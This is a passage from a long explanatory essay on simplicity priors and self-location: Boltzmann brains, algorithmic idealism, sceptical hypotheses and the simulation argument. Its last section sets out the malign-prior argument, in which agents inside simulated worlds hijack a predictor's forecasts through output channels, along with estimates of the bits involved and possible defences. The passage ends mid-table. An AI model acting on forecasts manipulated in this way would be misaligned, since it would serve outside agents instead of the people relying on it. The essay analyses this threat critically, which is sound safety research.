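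The objection identifies a real difference. If an instruction to switch to heads after a million tosses takes 40 bits, the observer gives a thousand heads in a row after that point a probability of about one in a trillion, far larger than the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for a fair coin. The post concedes that the forecasts can differ from those of physics by at most a constant factor, and asks why experiments haven't detected the factor. At a probability of one in a trillion, nobody will ever watch enough runs to notice it.

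### Boltzmann brains

The rules for self-location differ most over Boltzmann brains, the short-lived observers with false memories that form by chance in a hot gas. If the universe lasts long enough in a state that allows such fluctuations, they will vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and some will have exactly your memories. If you are equally likely to be any observer whose experience matches yours, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Self-indication raises this probability further, because it also favours the cosmological theories in which these brains are most numerous.

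The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), calls this conclusion cognitively unstable. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of learning physics are false, so you have no reason to trust the theory that led you to think you are one. Many cosmologists therefore count a surplus of Boltzmann brains against a model. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, works out how short a repeating universe's cycle must be for ordinary observers to remain the majority.

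Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, accept that the laws of physics and our present data would together make it likely that we are Boltzmann brains. But we know the laws only from records of past experiments, and those records would be worthless if we were Boltzmann brains. Trusting the records rules out our being Boltzmann brains, but without them we have no laws to base the argument on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to convicting a man on one security video while ignoring a second that clears him.

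*Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) examines the arguments on both sides of the Boltzmann brain debate, including those for the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy, or disorder, tends to increase. It finds that each argument depends on fixing the universe's entropy at a single moment and working outwards from there. The choice of moment is arbitrary, so in this respect neither the Boltzmann brain hypothesis nor the second law is more legitimate than the other.

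Ebtekar and colleagues are not satisfied with the charge of circularity. They agree that a Boltzmann brain couldn't discover the laws of physics, but knowing those laws by some other means shouldn't make anyone's reasoning worse. They argue that the trouble comes from having no preference among hypotheses, and would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. This is the no-free-lunch problem again. A learner that considers all continuations equally likely must expect the order in its experience to disappear immediately, as it does for a Boltzmann brain.

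They then give the learner more and more help. First it knows the laws but considers every state of the universe equally likely. This is the state of belief that fits a universe at maximum entropy, and the laws never change it. Next, the learner may choose the laws, provided that they obey the second law. One might think it could now simply look around and record what it sees, but suppose its memory and its environment hold one bit each:

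| Memory and environment before | After copying the environment into memory |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Four equally likely states have become two, which lowers the entropy by one bit. The second law forbids this in an isolated system. If the learner knew that its memory started at 0, only the first two rows would apply, the number of possible states would stay at two, and copying would be possible. But a learner that considers every state equally likely doesn't know what state its memory started in.

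Finally, Ebtekar and colleagues give the learner a gigabyte of memory with known contents. It can now make some measurements, but its beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte away from maximum entropy, which is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin in physical units. That is far too little to justify believing in a planet. People need much less than a planet's worth of data to believe in planets because they generalise, which a learner with no preference among hypotheses can't do.

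Ebtekar and colleagues take the argument of Wolpert and colleagues to support a prior that fixes some large-scale facts about both the Big Bang and the present and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. They call this unjustified, because we can't directly observe the state of the universe at either time. They prefer to start from actual observations and a universal prior, and conclude that a surplus of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model.

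This seems right about learners with no preference at all. Cosmologists, however, favour simple laws, and only then treat the matching observers within a universe as equally likely. For them the number of Boltzmann brains still matters, and showing that a uniform prior over everything is hopeless doesn't refute them. Giving less weight to observers with longer addresses does answer them. Chance matches for a robot's memories need such long addresses that all of them together get very little weight, even if the universe contains infinitely many. An ordinary robot outweighs them if its address is much shorter than the record of its memories. An address counted from the Big Bang should be that short, and it doesn't get longer when the universe lasts longer. As with the two cosmological theories, though, the conclusion depends on what the short addresses are like.

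### Doing without a location

Müller takes observation simplicity further than anyone else discussed here. In his *algorithmic idealism*, the question of which observer you are has no answer, because observers aren't located in a world. The first of the theory's two postulates is that everything there is to say about you at a given moment, including your possible pasts and futures, depends on your *self state*, an abstract pattern that contains your memories and experiences, conscious and unconscious. The second is that you will pass from this self state to another at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign.

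In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1. The probability of each is the Solomonoff forecast, adjusted so that the two add up to one. In this model the Solomonoff prior is the law of nature, and the physical process behind the robot's stream needs explaining. Ordinarily that process generates the stream, and the robot uses the prior to guess what comes next.

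Müller explains it with a theorem. Take any computable random process μ that could generate a stream, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Then

probability that your chances converge to those of μ ≥ 2^(−K(μ)).

Because the Solomonoff prior is a weighted average of processes, drawing a stream from it is roughly like drawing one process μ according to its weight and letting it run. Once enough of the stream has appeared, the prior's forecasts converge to those of μ. From then on, your observations look as if you lived in a world with simple probabilistic laws. The program for μ has to specify your place in that world as well as its laws, so K(μ) includes the bits needed to locate you.

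Other people are harder to account for. Your friend's body is part of the world you seem to inhabit, and the laws of that world give the probabilities of what you will see her do. The probabilities of what she will experience depend on her own self state. Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities nearly agree when her self state is much more complex than the shortest description of how it changes, and he expects this condition to hold for the people we meet. Where the condition fails, you could watch your friend enjoy a sunrise while she most probably experiences something else. Müller calls such cases probabilistic zombies.

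Müller holds that you are neither a brain on a planet nor a Boltzmann brain in a gas. Both contain your self state, and asking which one you really are makes no more sense than asking which of two five-fingered hands the number five is on. You can still ask what you will experience next. Your memories fit an orderly world, and an orderly continuation is easy to compute from them, while a burst of random radiation isn't. You should therefore expect an ordinary next moment no matter how many Boltzmann brains there are. Müller's approach also supplies the forecasts that Dai found lacking in UDASSA.

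The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world, presents his objections to Müller in their joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). They begin by asking what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one state to another, then surgery that divides a brain between two bodies leaves one body without a self. If a self is only a series of connected states, something must connect them. Philosophers who hold that view usually rely on continuity in space and time, but Müller's self states aren't in space or time. There are states in which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or throw the page away.

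Müller answers that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, and that his theory requires only self states, not selves. If someone duplicates Alice over and over, all the resulting people are conscious, and the probabilities express what she should expect beforehand. But he accepts that the comparison with quantum theory is imperfect, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and publish the statistics, while only Alice could check a prediction about what it is like to be duplicated.

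McQueen also objects that a Boltzmann brain's disintegration might be predictable from its self state, and therefore not improbable. A self state includes unconscious information. Just as an insect's nervous system might register the edge of a table before the insect falls, a Boltzmann brain's outer layers might register the hot gas around them. Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains are statistically independent of their surroundings, so they contain no useful information about what will happen next. He concedes that people know only part of their own self states, and that the theory doesn't yet explain what they should believe based on that part.

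In the bit model, self states never lose a bit, so observers can't forget anything, and Müller is still looking for a version in which they can. The model also makes only predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine, so it can't give definite numbers for short strings.

I think the treatment of Boltzmann brains also assumes much of what a sceptic would question. The second postulate makes induction reliable for every self state, so it's no surprise that Boltzmann brains turn out not to threaten induction. Müller openly presents the postulate as an extension of the scientific method to cases that physics doesn't cover, and he counts the appearance of a simple external world as evidence for it.

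Müller's theory also changes the problem of privilege. In an ordinary world, the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles after a uniform camera frame is false, and the robot gives it slightly too much weight. If the Solomonoff prior is the law of nature, that weight is an actual chance, and something like one robot in a trillion would find that physics did depend on its camera. Müller says large fluctuations in the laws of nature could refute his theory, but a chance of one in a trillion is too small to test. It would still be strange for a physicist to have to believe that physics has even that small a chance of depending on a robot's camera.

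## Being simulated, and other sceptical hypotheses

Müller's theory explains why a world appears to exist without first assuming one. Most people assume that an external world causes their experiences. Descartes asked how he could know this, since a powerful demon might be producing the same experiences to deceive him. A modern version replaces the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it signals from a computer. Philosophers call these *sceptical hypotheses*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with everyday doubts, which one can settle by learning some further fact. A philosophical sceptic denies that any evidence could distinguish the real world from a perfect counterfeit.

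### When only the priors differ

Suppose that the robot's camera faces a real room, or else that someone has cut the camera's cable and is feeding in a perfect simulation of the room. Call these hypotheses R and V, and let e be everything the robot has recorded. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | e) / P(V | e) = [P(e | R) / P(e | V)] × [P(R) / P(V)].

If both hypotheses give the record the same probability, the first fraction on the right is one and the odds do not change, as with the alternating and sticking lamps before the fifth bit.

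This holds only for a carefully specified deceiver. If the demon might show the robot anything, a long, orderly film of a room is very improbable, and Michael Huemer has used this to argue that we are probably not brains in vats. The sceptic can reply by specifying a demon who imitates ordinary physics. That raises the likelihood but should lower the prior, as with a theory invented to fit a constant that had already been measured. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, sets such arguments aside by defining the real-world and sceptical hypotheses so that each implies all of one's evidence. Only a difference in priors can then favour the real world.

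### Explaining with less

One reason to give the real world a higher prior is that it explains our experiences better, an idea that Bradley traces to John Locke. *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Vogel 1990) gives an influential version. If a coin is real and round, that explains why it looks round from above, looks narrow from the side, and rolls, whereas saying only that a demon causes our experiences explains none of these.

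The sceptic can copy this explanation piece by piece. The vat's computer could keep a file for each object, recording its position and shape, and update the files just as physics would change the objects. The coin's file would then explain everything the real coin explains.

Vogel replies that the copy needs extra rules. Two solid bodies can't be in the same place, and he takes this to follow from what it is to be a body in space. Nothing about two computer files stops them from containing the same position, so the sceptic must add a rule against it. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) similarly argues that objects in space explain the spatial content of what we see better than the traditional sceptical hypotheses do.

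Even in the real world, this rule probably depends on a physical law. Two beams of light can cross at the same point, and physicists use a law about electrons to explain why two stones can't. Matthew Gifford has also objected that Vogel's argument would remove doubts we ought to have. If you learned that scientists had put thousands of brains into vats last night, you should worry that yours was one of them, however elegantly a real coin explains what you see.

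Vogel's advantage is even harder to find if we measure simplicity by program length. A program that simulates the room stores positions as numbers and needs a rule to keep solid things apart, whether we call the result a room or a set of files. If nothing exists outside the vat's computer, the real-world hypothesis and its copy are the same program, so they aren't competing hypotheses under the Solomonoff prior. The vat hypothesis needs extra bits to describe the scientist, the vat and the wiring.

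Reynolds argues in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses* that perception justifies our beliefs about the world without any inference to the best explanation, and that sceptical arguments mislead us into thinking otherwise. That may be true of people, but a robot that calculates all its beliefs from a prior and a camera file has no other source of justification.

### How much parsimony helps

Huemer set out two general arguments for giving simpler theories higher priors. Bradley grants both and works out what they imply about scepticism.

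The first, the *bounded asymmetry argument*, starts from the fact that anything has a simplest theory but no most complicated one, because one can always add another entity. The probabilities of infinitely many theories must add up to one, so they must eventually fall as complexity increases. Putting the peak at some middling level of complexity would be arbitrary, so the simplest theories should be the most probable.

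Bradley builds a series of sceptical hypotheses. At level 1, nobody ever makes a realistic simulation. At level 2, one scientist does, at level 3 someone inside that simulation makes another, and so on without end. Level 1 has the highest prior, and if only simulated people are deceived, it implies that you see the world roughly as it is.

The trouble is that the argument doesn't fix how fast the priors fall.

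| Each level's prior compared with the one before | Prior of level 1 | Prior of all other levels together |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 90% | 10% |
| One half | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

Bradley concludes that the support for the real world is small. He expects the other levels together to outweigh level 1, and suggests that with infinitely many levels the difference between the first two is vanishingly small. This seems too pessimistic, since the top row also has infinitely many levels. But he is right that the argument alone doesn't guarantee a large difference. Under the Solomonoff prior, the difference depends on how many more bits each further level takes to describe. If it takes 20 more bits, for example, each level is about a million times less probable than the one before.

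Huemer's second argument, the *numerousness argument*, is that there are more ways for a complicated theory to be true. If three simple theories share half the probability equally and five complicated ones share the other half, each simple theory gets 1/6 and each complicated one 1/10. A single universe either obeys Newton's laws or doesn't, which makes two possibilities. If it contains a simulation that also may or may not obey them, there are four. Sceptical hypotheses also leave open whether anyone intends the deception, and whether the apparent world consists of computer code or of a dream. As Bradley points out, dividing the probability among more possibilities lowers the probability of each particular sceptical story without changing the total for its level of complexity, and the total is what matters to someone who wonders whether they are deceived at all.

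Bradley also applies the two arguments to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which everyone lives inside a huge cube of white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun and some mirrors cast each bird's shadow on both the ceiling and a wall. When two shadows move together, the people inside have reason to suppose there is one bird rather than two, because one is the smaller number and leaves fewer questions open. Again, the arguments show which hypothesis to prefer but not by how much. Bradley concludes overall that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

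### Bostrom's simulation argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) starts from a claim about technology rather than the mere possibility that we are being deceived. His first premise is that a computer could be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses.

The second is that an advanced civilisation could run a great many such simulations. Bostrom estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simulating the minds of everyone who has ever lived, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would then take about 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could complete an ancestor-simulation in one second with about a millionth of its processing power.

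Next comes some arithmetic. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this advanced, or "posthuman", stage, g the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If simulated and original histories contain equally many people on average, then

fraction of people who are simulated = fgN / (fgN + 1).

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, and only one in a thousand of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations. If each interested civilisation ran a billion, the average number of simulations per civilisation, fgN, would be 1,000, and 99.9% of people would be simulated. Since N, the number each interested civilisation runs, could be enormous, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do run ancestor-simulations,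 or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The final premise turns this fraction into a degree of belief. Under Bostrom's *bland indifference principle*, if you know that a fraction x of people are simulated and have no information about whether you are one of them, the probability you assign to being simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no detectable effects. If x% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, your probability of carrying it is x%. Birch notes in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* that Bostrom argues for this principle independently of the three alternatives.

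Simplicity plays no part in this argument. The indifference principle applies only to the question of which observer you are, and it doesn't determine how probable it is that the world contains many simulations. Bostrom suggests spreading one's belief about evenly over the three alternatives, which makes the probability of being simulated roughly a third. Someone who values simplicity could dispute that figure in two ways. First, Bradley notes that the bounded asymmetry argument lowers the prior of worlds with many simulated people, even for someone who accepts the indifference principle. Second, a learner that weights observers by the length of their description would reject the principle, for the same reason that the robots in rooms 1 and 2 didn't consider their rooms equally likely.

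Birch's own objection is that anyone who accepts the argument must trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers while treating our evidence that we are made of flesh as worthless. This resembles Carroll's complaint about Boltzmann brains. Bostrom can answer that if the evidence about computers is sound, it points to simulations, and if we are simulated, our simulators plainly have computers.

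The astrophysicist Franco Vazza raised another objection in 2025, arguing that a universe like ours could not compute a similar universe. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post by critics who published a reply to him, argues that this misses Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom himself had said that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without new physics. His estimate of the computation needed covers brains, with their surroundings simulated only where somebody looks.

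### Comparing the lengths

How many bits would a hypothesis of being simulated add? Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, reports a comparison by Wei Dai. Imagine a planet like ours and, in another universe with the same laws, a host civilisation that has colonised its surroundings and runs a trillion simulations of the planet at once. To keep things simple, Dai treats each simulation as a full-scale physical reconstruction, and both universes as deterministic. The lengths of the shortest programs for an observer's experience are then

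original planet = laws + starting conditions of its universe + pointer to the planet

one simulation = the same laws + starting conditions of the host's universe + pointer to the simulation.

Both programs contain the same laws, so the length of those laws doesn't affect the comparison. The second program also doesn't have to describe the host's history, technology or intentions, because these develop from the starting conditions when the program runs. A further level of simulation can therefore take far fewer bits to describe than its elaborate machinery suggests.

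Suppose the laws take 16,000 bits to specify and each universe's starting conditions take 500. Hutter's coordinates for one cubic metre and one second add about 330. If the two universes are the same size, locating a cubic metre takes the same number of bits in either, so both programs come to 16,830 bits, plus the same instructions for reading the camera. The robot should then give one simulation the same weight as the original planet.

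The lengths differ if the host's universe needs special starting conditions, or if the simulations run so late in its history that specifying the time takes many more bits, a problem Wyeth credits to Abram Demski. They also differ if the host's universe has different laws from ours. The second program must then contain the host's laws and also pick out ours from all the laws the host simulates. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like ours fairly often become hosts. If only one in a million does, the simulations are penalised by about 20 bits, though a trillion simulations per host could more than make up for it.

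If a trillion simulations each have the same weight as the planet, the odds are a trillion to one that the robot is in a simulation. Dai draws this conclusion, but it depends on the form of the shortest pointers. Hutter's list of stars and planets located the Earth in only 78 bits. If the robot finds the host in the same way and then needs the simulation's number on a list of a trillion, that number takes another 40 bits, because a trillion is about 2⁴⁰.

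| Pointer to the original planet | Pointer to one simulation | Total weight of a trillion simulations, compared with the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, 330 bits | Coordinates, 330 bits | A trillion to 1 |
| List of stars and planets, 78 bits | The host's planet, 78 bits, and a number, 40 bits | About 1 to 1 |
| List of stars and planets, 78 bits | As above, with 20 bits of instructions for recognising a simulation | About 1 to a million |

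In the second row, the host could run a thousand times as many simulations without gaining any weight, because the number identifying each of them would be ten bits longer.

Wyeth adds a consideration in the simulations' favour. A program for the planet has to pick out an inhabited place, and a robot's sensor within it, from a universe that is mostly empty space, dust and stars. A host that cares only about decision-makers would simulate only places that contain them, so a program that points to one of its simulations can leave out much of this information. Wyeth can't tell whether this shortens the program by more than specifying the host lengthens it, but no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed. The difference arises because the Solomonoff prior belongs to a Cartesian agent, which doesn't expect in advance to be running on a physical machine. If the robot took it as given that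 it was a machine on an inhabited planet, neither program would have to specify that information.

None of this affects the robot's forecasts as long as the simulations run exactly as the planet does, because all the programs predict the same next bit. The programs' weights begin to affect its forecasts if simulators intervene for their own ends.

### What each measure implies

Under observation simplicity, the lengths of the pointers determine the probability of being simulated, and nobody knows the shortest pointers. The measure does give some protection against Descartes' demon and the lone scientist with a vat. A single vat in a world with our laws needs its own pointer and gets no extra weight from having a trillion copies, so it can be about as probable as the original planet only if its pointer is about as short. Bostrom decides such cases by the number of copies. He says that most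 simulated people would be in single-mind simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of these as ancestor-simulations.

Preferring simple laws doesn't settle whether the robot is on the original planet or in a simulation in a universe with the same laws. That also requires a rule for counting observers, and the choice of rule matters more than the laws do. Suppose two universes have equally simple laws and starting conditions. Each contains one original planet, but only the second also contains a trillion simulations of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, each universe keeps a probability of a half, so the probability that the robot is simulated is just under a half. Under the self-indication assumption, the second universe is more probable because it has more observers, and the robot has only about two chances in a trillion of being on an original planet. Law simplicity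 favours the program that runs every possible program. That program contains infinitely many simulations, so neither rule gives a fraction of observers who are simulated until someone decides how to count them.

When laws and bridge rules carry separate penalties, the answer depends on the size of those penalties. In the second row of the table, a simulation's pointer is 40 bits longer than the planet's. If a bit of location carries half the usual penalty, each simulation has about a millionth of the planet's weight, and a trillion of them outweigh it by about a million to one. If a bit of location carries double the penalty, the planet outweighs all the simulations by about a trillion to one. Reducing the penalty also creates a technical problem, because at half the usual penalty an endless numbered list of simulations has infinite total weight. Anyone who wants a reduced penalty therefore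 has to cut off the list or find another way to keep the total finite.

### Universes that simulate one another

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves that the original and the simulation need not be in separate places, with one clearly running the other, as they have been so far. Wolpert models a universe as a computer and its surroundings, evolving together in discrete steps, and considers two properties that a universe might have. One is that a computer program could work out its whole evolution. The other is that it contains a computer that can run any program, with as much memory as it needs.

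A universe with the second property can simulate any universe with the first. A universe with both can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation, if the second property holds in a slightly stricter form, in which the computer starts with only its program and reads the data from its surroundings. Wolpert avoids an infinite regress, in which the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself and so on, by using a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. The theorem shows how to write a program that uses its own complete text, so the program doesn't need to store an endless series of copies of itself.

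Suppose a laptop starts at noon and must work out the exact state of the universe at one o'clock. Wolpert proves that a program can do this, but that it always finishes after one. If it finished at exactly one o'clock, the laptop's memory would have to contain a description of itself and of everything else, which would be longer than the memory's own contents. If it finishes later, its output can include the unfinished calculation that was in its memory at one.

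If universe A can simulate universe B, and B can simulate C, then A can also simulate C. These chains can form loops, so we could be simulating the beings who are simulating us. The loops undermine an informal argument that the levels of simulation must eventually run out because each has less computing power than the one above. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, which announced the paper's publication in December 2025, highlights these loops and the possibility of several versions of you that are all, mathematically, you. Wolpert also shows that no algorithm can decide, in general, which universes a given universe can simulate.

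Wolpert thinks self-simulation may mean there is no such thing as the probability that we are simulated. If we simulated ourselves, we would be both the simulators and the simulated, with further copies of us nested inside, and it's unclear how many of them to count. He adds that nobody can spread probability evenly over the infinitely many universes in his model.

If such loops exist, this is a problem for Bostrom's fraction and for any other rule that counts observers equally. Wolpert proves only that they are possible, and he doesn't claim that our universe has either property. His result about delays also limits the problem, because each copy lags at least one step behind the computer running it. Only finitely many levels can therefore be under way at any moment, although their number may grow for ever.

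Length-based weights avoid this obstacle because they aren't uniform. Specifying the level of a copy nested a thousand levels down takes some bits, and the weights of all the copies have a finite sum, like those of the robots in the endless row of rooms. No algorithm can decide which universes simulate which, but this makes little difference to the Solomonoff prior, which no computer can calculate anyway. Wolpert also questions whether a degree of belief about being simulated means anything when no decision depends on it. That doubt doesn't apply to a robot that would act differently if it thought it was in a simulation.

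## How agents inside the hypotheses could manipulate predictions

Simulators can affect the robot's forecasts only by interfering. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some would interfere, and that the Solomonoff prior is malign because it gives these simulators enough weight to control important forecasts. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 that develop or dispute versions of his argument.

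### Four premises

Suppose the robot must choose between two designs for a powerful machine, and it uses the Solomonoff prior to forecast what its camera will record after each choice. Its hypotheses are programs, and some of those programs compute whole worlds. Christiano's argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs compute worlds in which agents evolve and eventually control much of their surroundings.
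2. Some of those agents discover that their world has short laws. They infer that it contributes to the Solomonoff priors people use in other worlds, and they want to influence the decisions those people make.
3. They work out which observation streams people are feeding into such priors before important decisions. They reproduce those streams in a part of their own world that a short program might read as its output, and at the decisive moment they write something else.
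4. The programs that read these messages have a combined weight that rivals or exceeds that of the honest hypothesis, which describes the robot's actual surroundings.

If all four are true, the agents largely determine the robot's forecast at the decisive moment. They do this without touching the robot, and nobody has to run their world on a computer, because the prior is a mathematical sum that includes their program as a term.

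Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, writes 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could make this program write any message. The program is too long to have much weight, so agents would look for places in their own world that a shorter program might read. Such a place, together with the rule for reading it, is an *output channel*.

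### A shorter route through another language

Premise 4 seems odd at first, because a program that reaches the robot's camera through another civilisation sounds longer than one that goes straight there. Xu answers with an invented programming language, python^10, which is the same as Python except that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row.

In python^10, a version of Python whose command names are ten times as long, the command exec takes forty characters. It runs any quoted text as ordinary Python, so a programmer can write exec once and put the rest of the program in quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters directly and 66 with exec, and longer programs save far more. The shortest version of nearly every program in python^10 is therefore a Python program with exec in front. If python^10 had safety features that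 Python lacked, almost none of these shortest programs would have them.

In the analogy, python^10 is the universal machine, and Python is a simple world with agents in it. Describing the agents and letting them describe the robot's stream might take fewer bits than describing the stream directly. But unlike exec, which runs whatever text it receives, the agents can change the message.

A program could predict what a person will type next by simulating the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, but these direct methods require a lot of information. The Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, and listing their states would take something like 10⁵¹ bits, whereas a person's senses deliver only about 10¹⁶ bits in a lifetime. A program that starts from the beginning of the universe doesn't need this list, but it must then find the person, which agents in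 another universe might already have done.

### The anthropic update

Christiano's argument depends on a step called the *anthropic update*. An honest program has to pick out the robot's camera from every place in the universe where one could read off bits. The agents ignore nearly all of these places and divide their messages among only the bit streams that somebody is feeding into a Solomonoff prior when making an important decision.

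Let h(x) be the total weight of the honest programs for the robot's stream x, and let h(T) be the total honest weight of all the streams the agents want to influence. If the agents imitate these streams in proportion to their honest weights, they imitate x with probability h(x)/h(T). Let w be the total weight of the programs that read the agents' messages. Then

weight of the agents' programs for x = w × h(x) / h(T).

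This is greater than h(x) whenever w is greater than h(T). The complexity of the robot's own situation cancels out, because the agents face it too.

Suppose that streams worth influencing have one billionth of the honest weight, and that the programs that read the agents' messages have a weight of one in a million. The agents' programs then outweigh the honest ones by a thousand to one on every stream they imitate. If the agents' programs instead had a weight of one in a trillion, the honest programs would outweigh them by a thousand to one. The agents gain weight on their chosen streams only by predicting all other streams very badly, but they don't care about those.

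The agents can also choose their targets by universal machine. A world with a short program on one machine may have a much longer one on another, so the agents can ignore everybody whose prior uses an unsuitable machine, where their messages would have carried little weight anyway. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable machine. Concentrating on those worlds would multiply the agents' weight in each by a million to a billion. If only one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, they gain another factor of a thousand. Together, the two gains are worth 30 to 40 bits.

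This suggests choosing the machine at random as a defence, for example by using very precise historical data. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would lose the factor of a million to a billion. Xu notes that this fails if some agents can simulate the history accurately, or if agents in different worlds can coordinate to cover many machines between them.

### Why a good prior would leave this opening

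If the agents' reasoning is sound, it's puzzling that the Solomonoff prior doesn't already include it. Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a related reason: if correct reasoning implies that the robot may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and making the robot do so isn't an attack.

Conversations with other researchers changed Wyeth's mind by April 2025. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a machine inside the world it predicts, although anyone who builds a predictor knows that it will. Hypotheses about simulators who care only about decision-makers therefore get an arguably unjustified advantage.

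Wyeth compares this to an argument for God that might tempt someone who separates mind from matter. The argument is that it seems unlikely you would be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the world and takes a personal interest in you. People who already take for granted that they think don't need this explanation.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, and isn't sure the question matters for AI safety. For the manipulation to work, the agents' world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care strongly about influencing other worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. The robot's world would have to be computable, and the robot would have to be able to reason about the agents' world despite its complexity.

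### How soft the numbers are

Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive, to estimate the length of a program that simulates a world with agents. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. A starting pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight square takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes, and a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" might take 2 more. With the 6-byte version of the game, the total is 16 bytes. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

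Xu compares this with the information in the fact that somebody is using a particular version of the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. Most programs don't simulate universes, most universes may have no observers, and very few observers consult such a prior. Xu thinks that specifying all of this takes at least a megabyte (about a million bytes). Even a 1,000-byte world would take only a thousandth of that. In the formula above, w would be at least 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ and h(T) about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the agents would win overwhelmingly.

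Both estimates are uncertain. Nobody knows whether any pattern in an eight-by-eight square leads to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game. The 16 bytes also don't include whatever is needed for the agents to want to influence other worlds and to choose the right channel.

The megabyte figure is even more doubtful, and Xu concedes that the reasoning behind it may be backwards. A megabyte of facts about the robot's situation doesn't require a megabyte of program. If physics takes 16,000 bits, and locating a robot and reading its camera takes another 16,000, an honest program for one such stream is only 4,000 bytes long. The total h(T) can't be smaller than the weight of any single program it includes, so it would be at least 2⁻³²⁰⁰⁰. The agents would still have the advantage at the top of Xu's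 range, but the steps Xu leaves out could eliminate it.

### Finding a channel the robot might read

The shortest rules for reading a world may be useless to the agents. In the Game of Life, an obvious rule reads one particular cell starting at the first step, but that cell will have produced a long string of bits before any agents evolve. Much of a universe may also be too far away for its inhabitants to affect. Some rules might read a cell so often that no machine could change it fast enough.

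Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty. A program for the robot's stream can't begin at the first moment of the universe either, since it must wait until someone builds the camera. Large numbers such as 10¹⁰⁰ have short descriptions, so starting late needn't make a program much longer. A program could also wait for a pattern that never occurs naturally and begin reading when someone creates it. The agents could then prepare for as long as they liked, and they could calculate a message in advance if the channel was too fast for them to think between bits.

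A more radical objection is that the agents can't know how any program reads their world. In the formal model, the machine computes the world in its working memory and writes its output somewhere else. Nothing in the world depends on that output, so no experiment inside the world can reveal how it is produced. For every program that writes 1 in some situation, an equally long one writes 0. If a machine has 80 instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or write nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 2¹²⁷, and the agents have almost no evidence about which is right. Agents who suspected that their world's output had matched a real stream so far would have good reason to change nothing.

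Christiano answers that the agents don't need to know. Suppose they encode the robot's stream in flashes of light at two frequencies, one for 0 and the other for 1. Some programs will swap the two and output a stream with every bit flipped. The robot's record rules these programs out immediately, so they don't cancel the programs that read the code correctly. The same ambiguity halves the weight of programs that read the robot's camera. The agents therefore need to control a larger share of the possible reading rules than the share that happens to read one ordinary camera. They can try many channels at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras.

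This seems to defeat the claim that manipulation is impossible, so the remaining dispute is quantitative. After a long exchange with Christiano, one critic estimated how many bits each step would take and compared the total with a program that performs the anthropic update directly. That program is instructed to output the streams people use for important decisions, in proportion to their weights. It gains as much from targeting those streams as the agents do, but it has no goals and never deviates.

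| Step | Best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their world has produced no output yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
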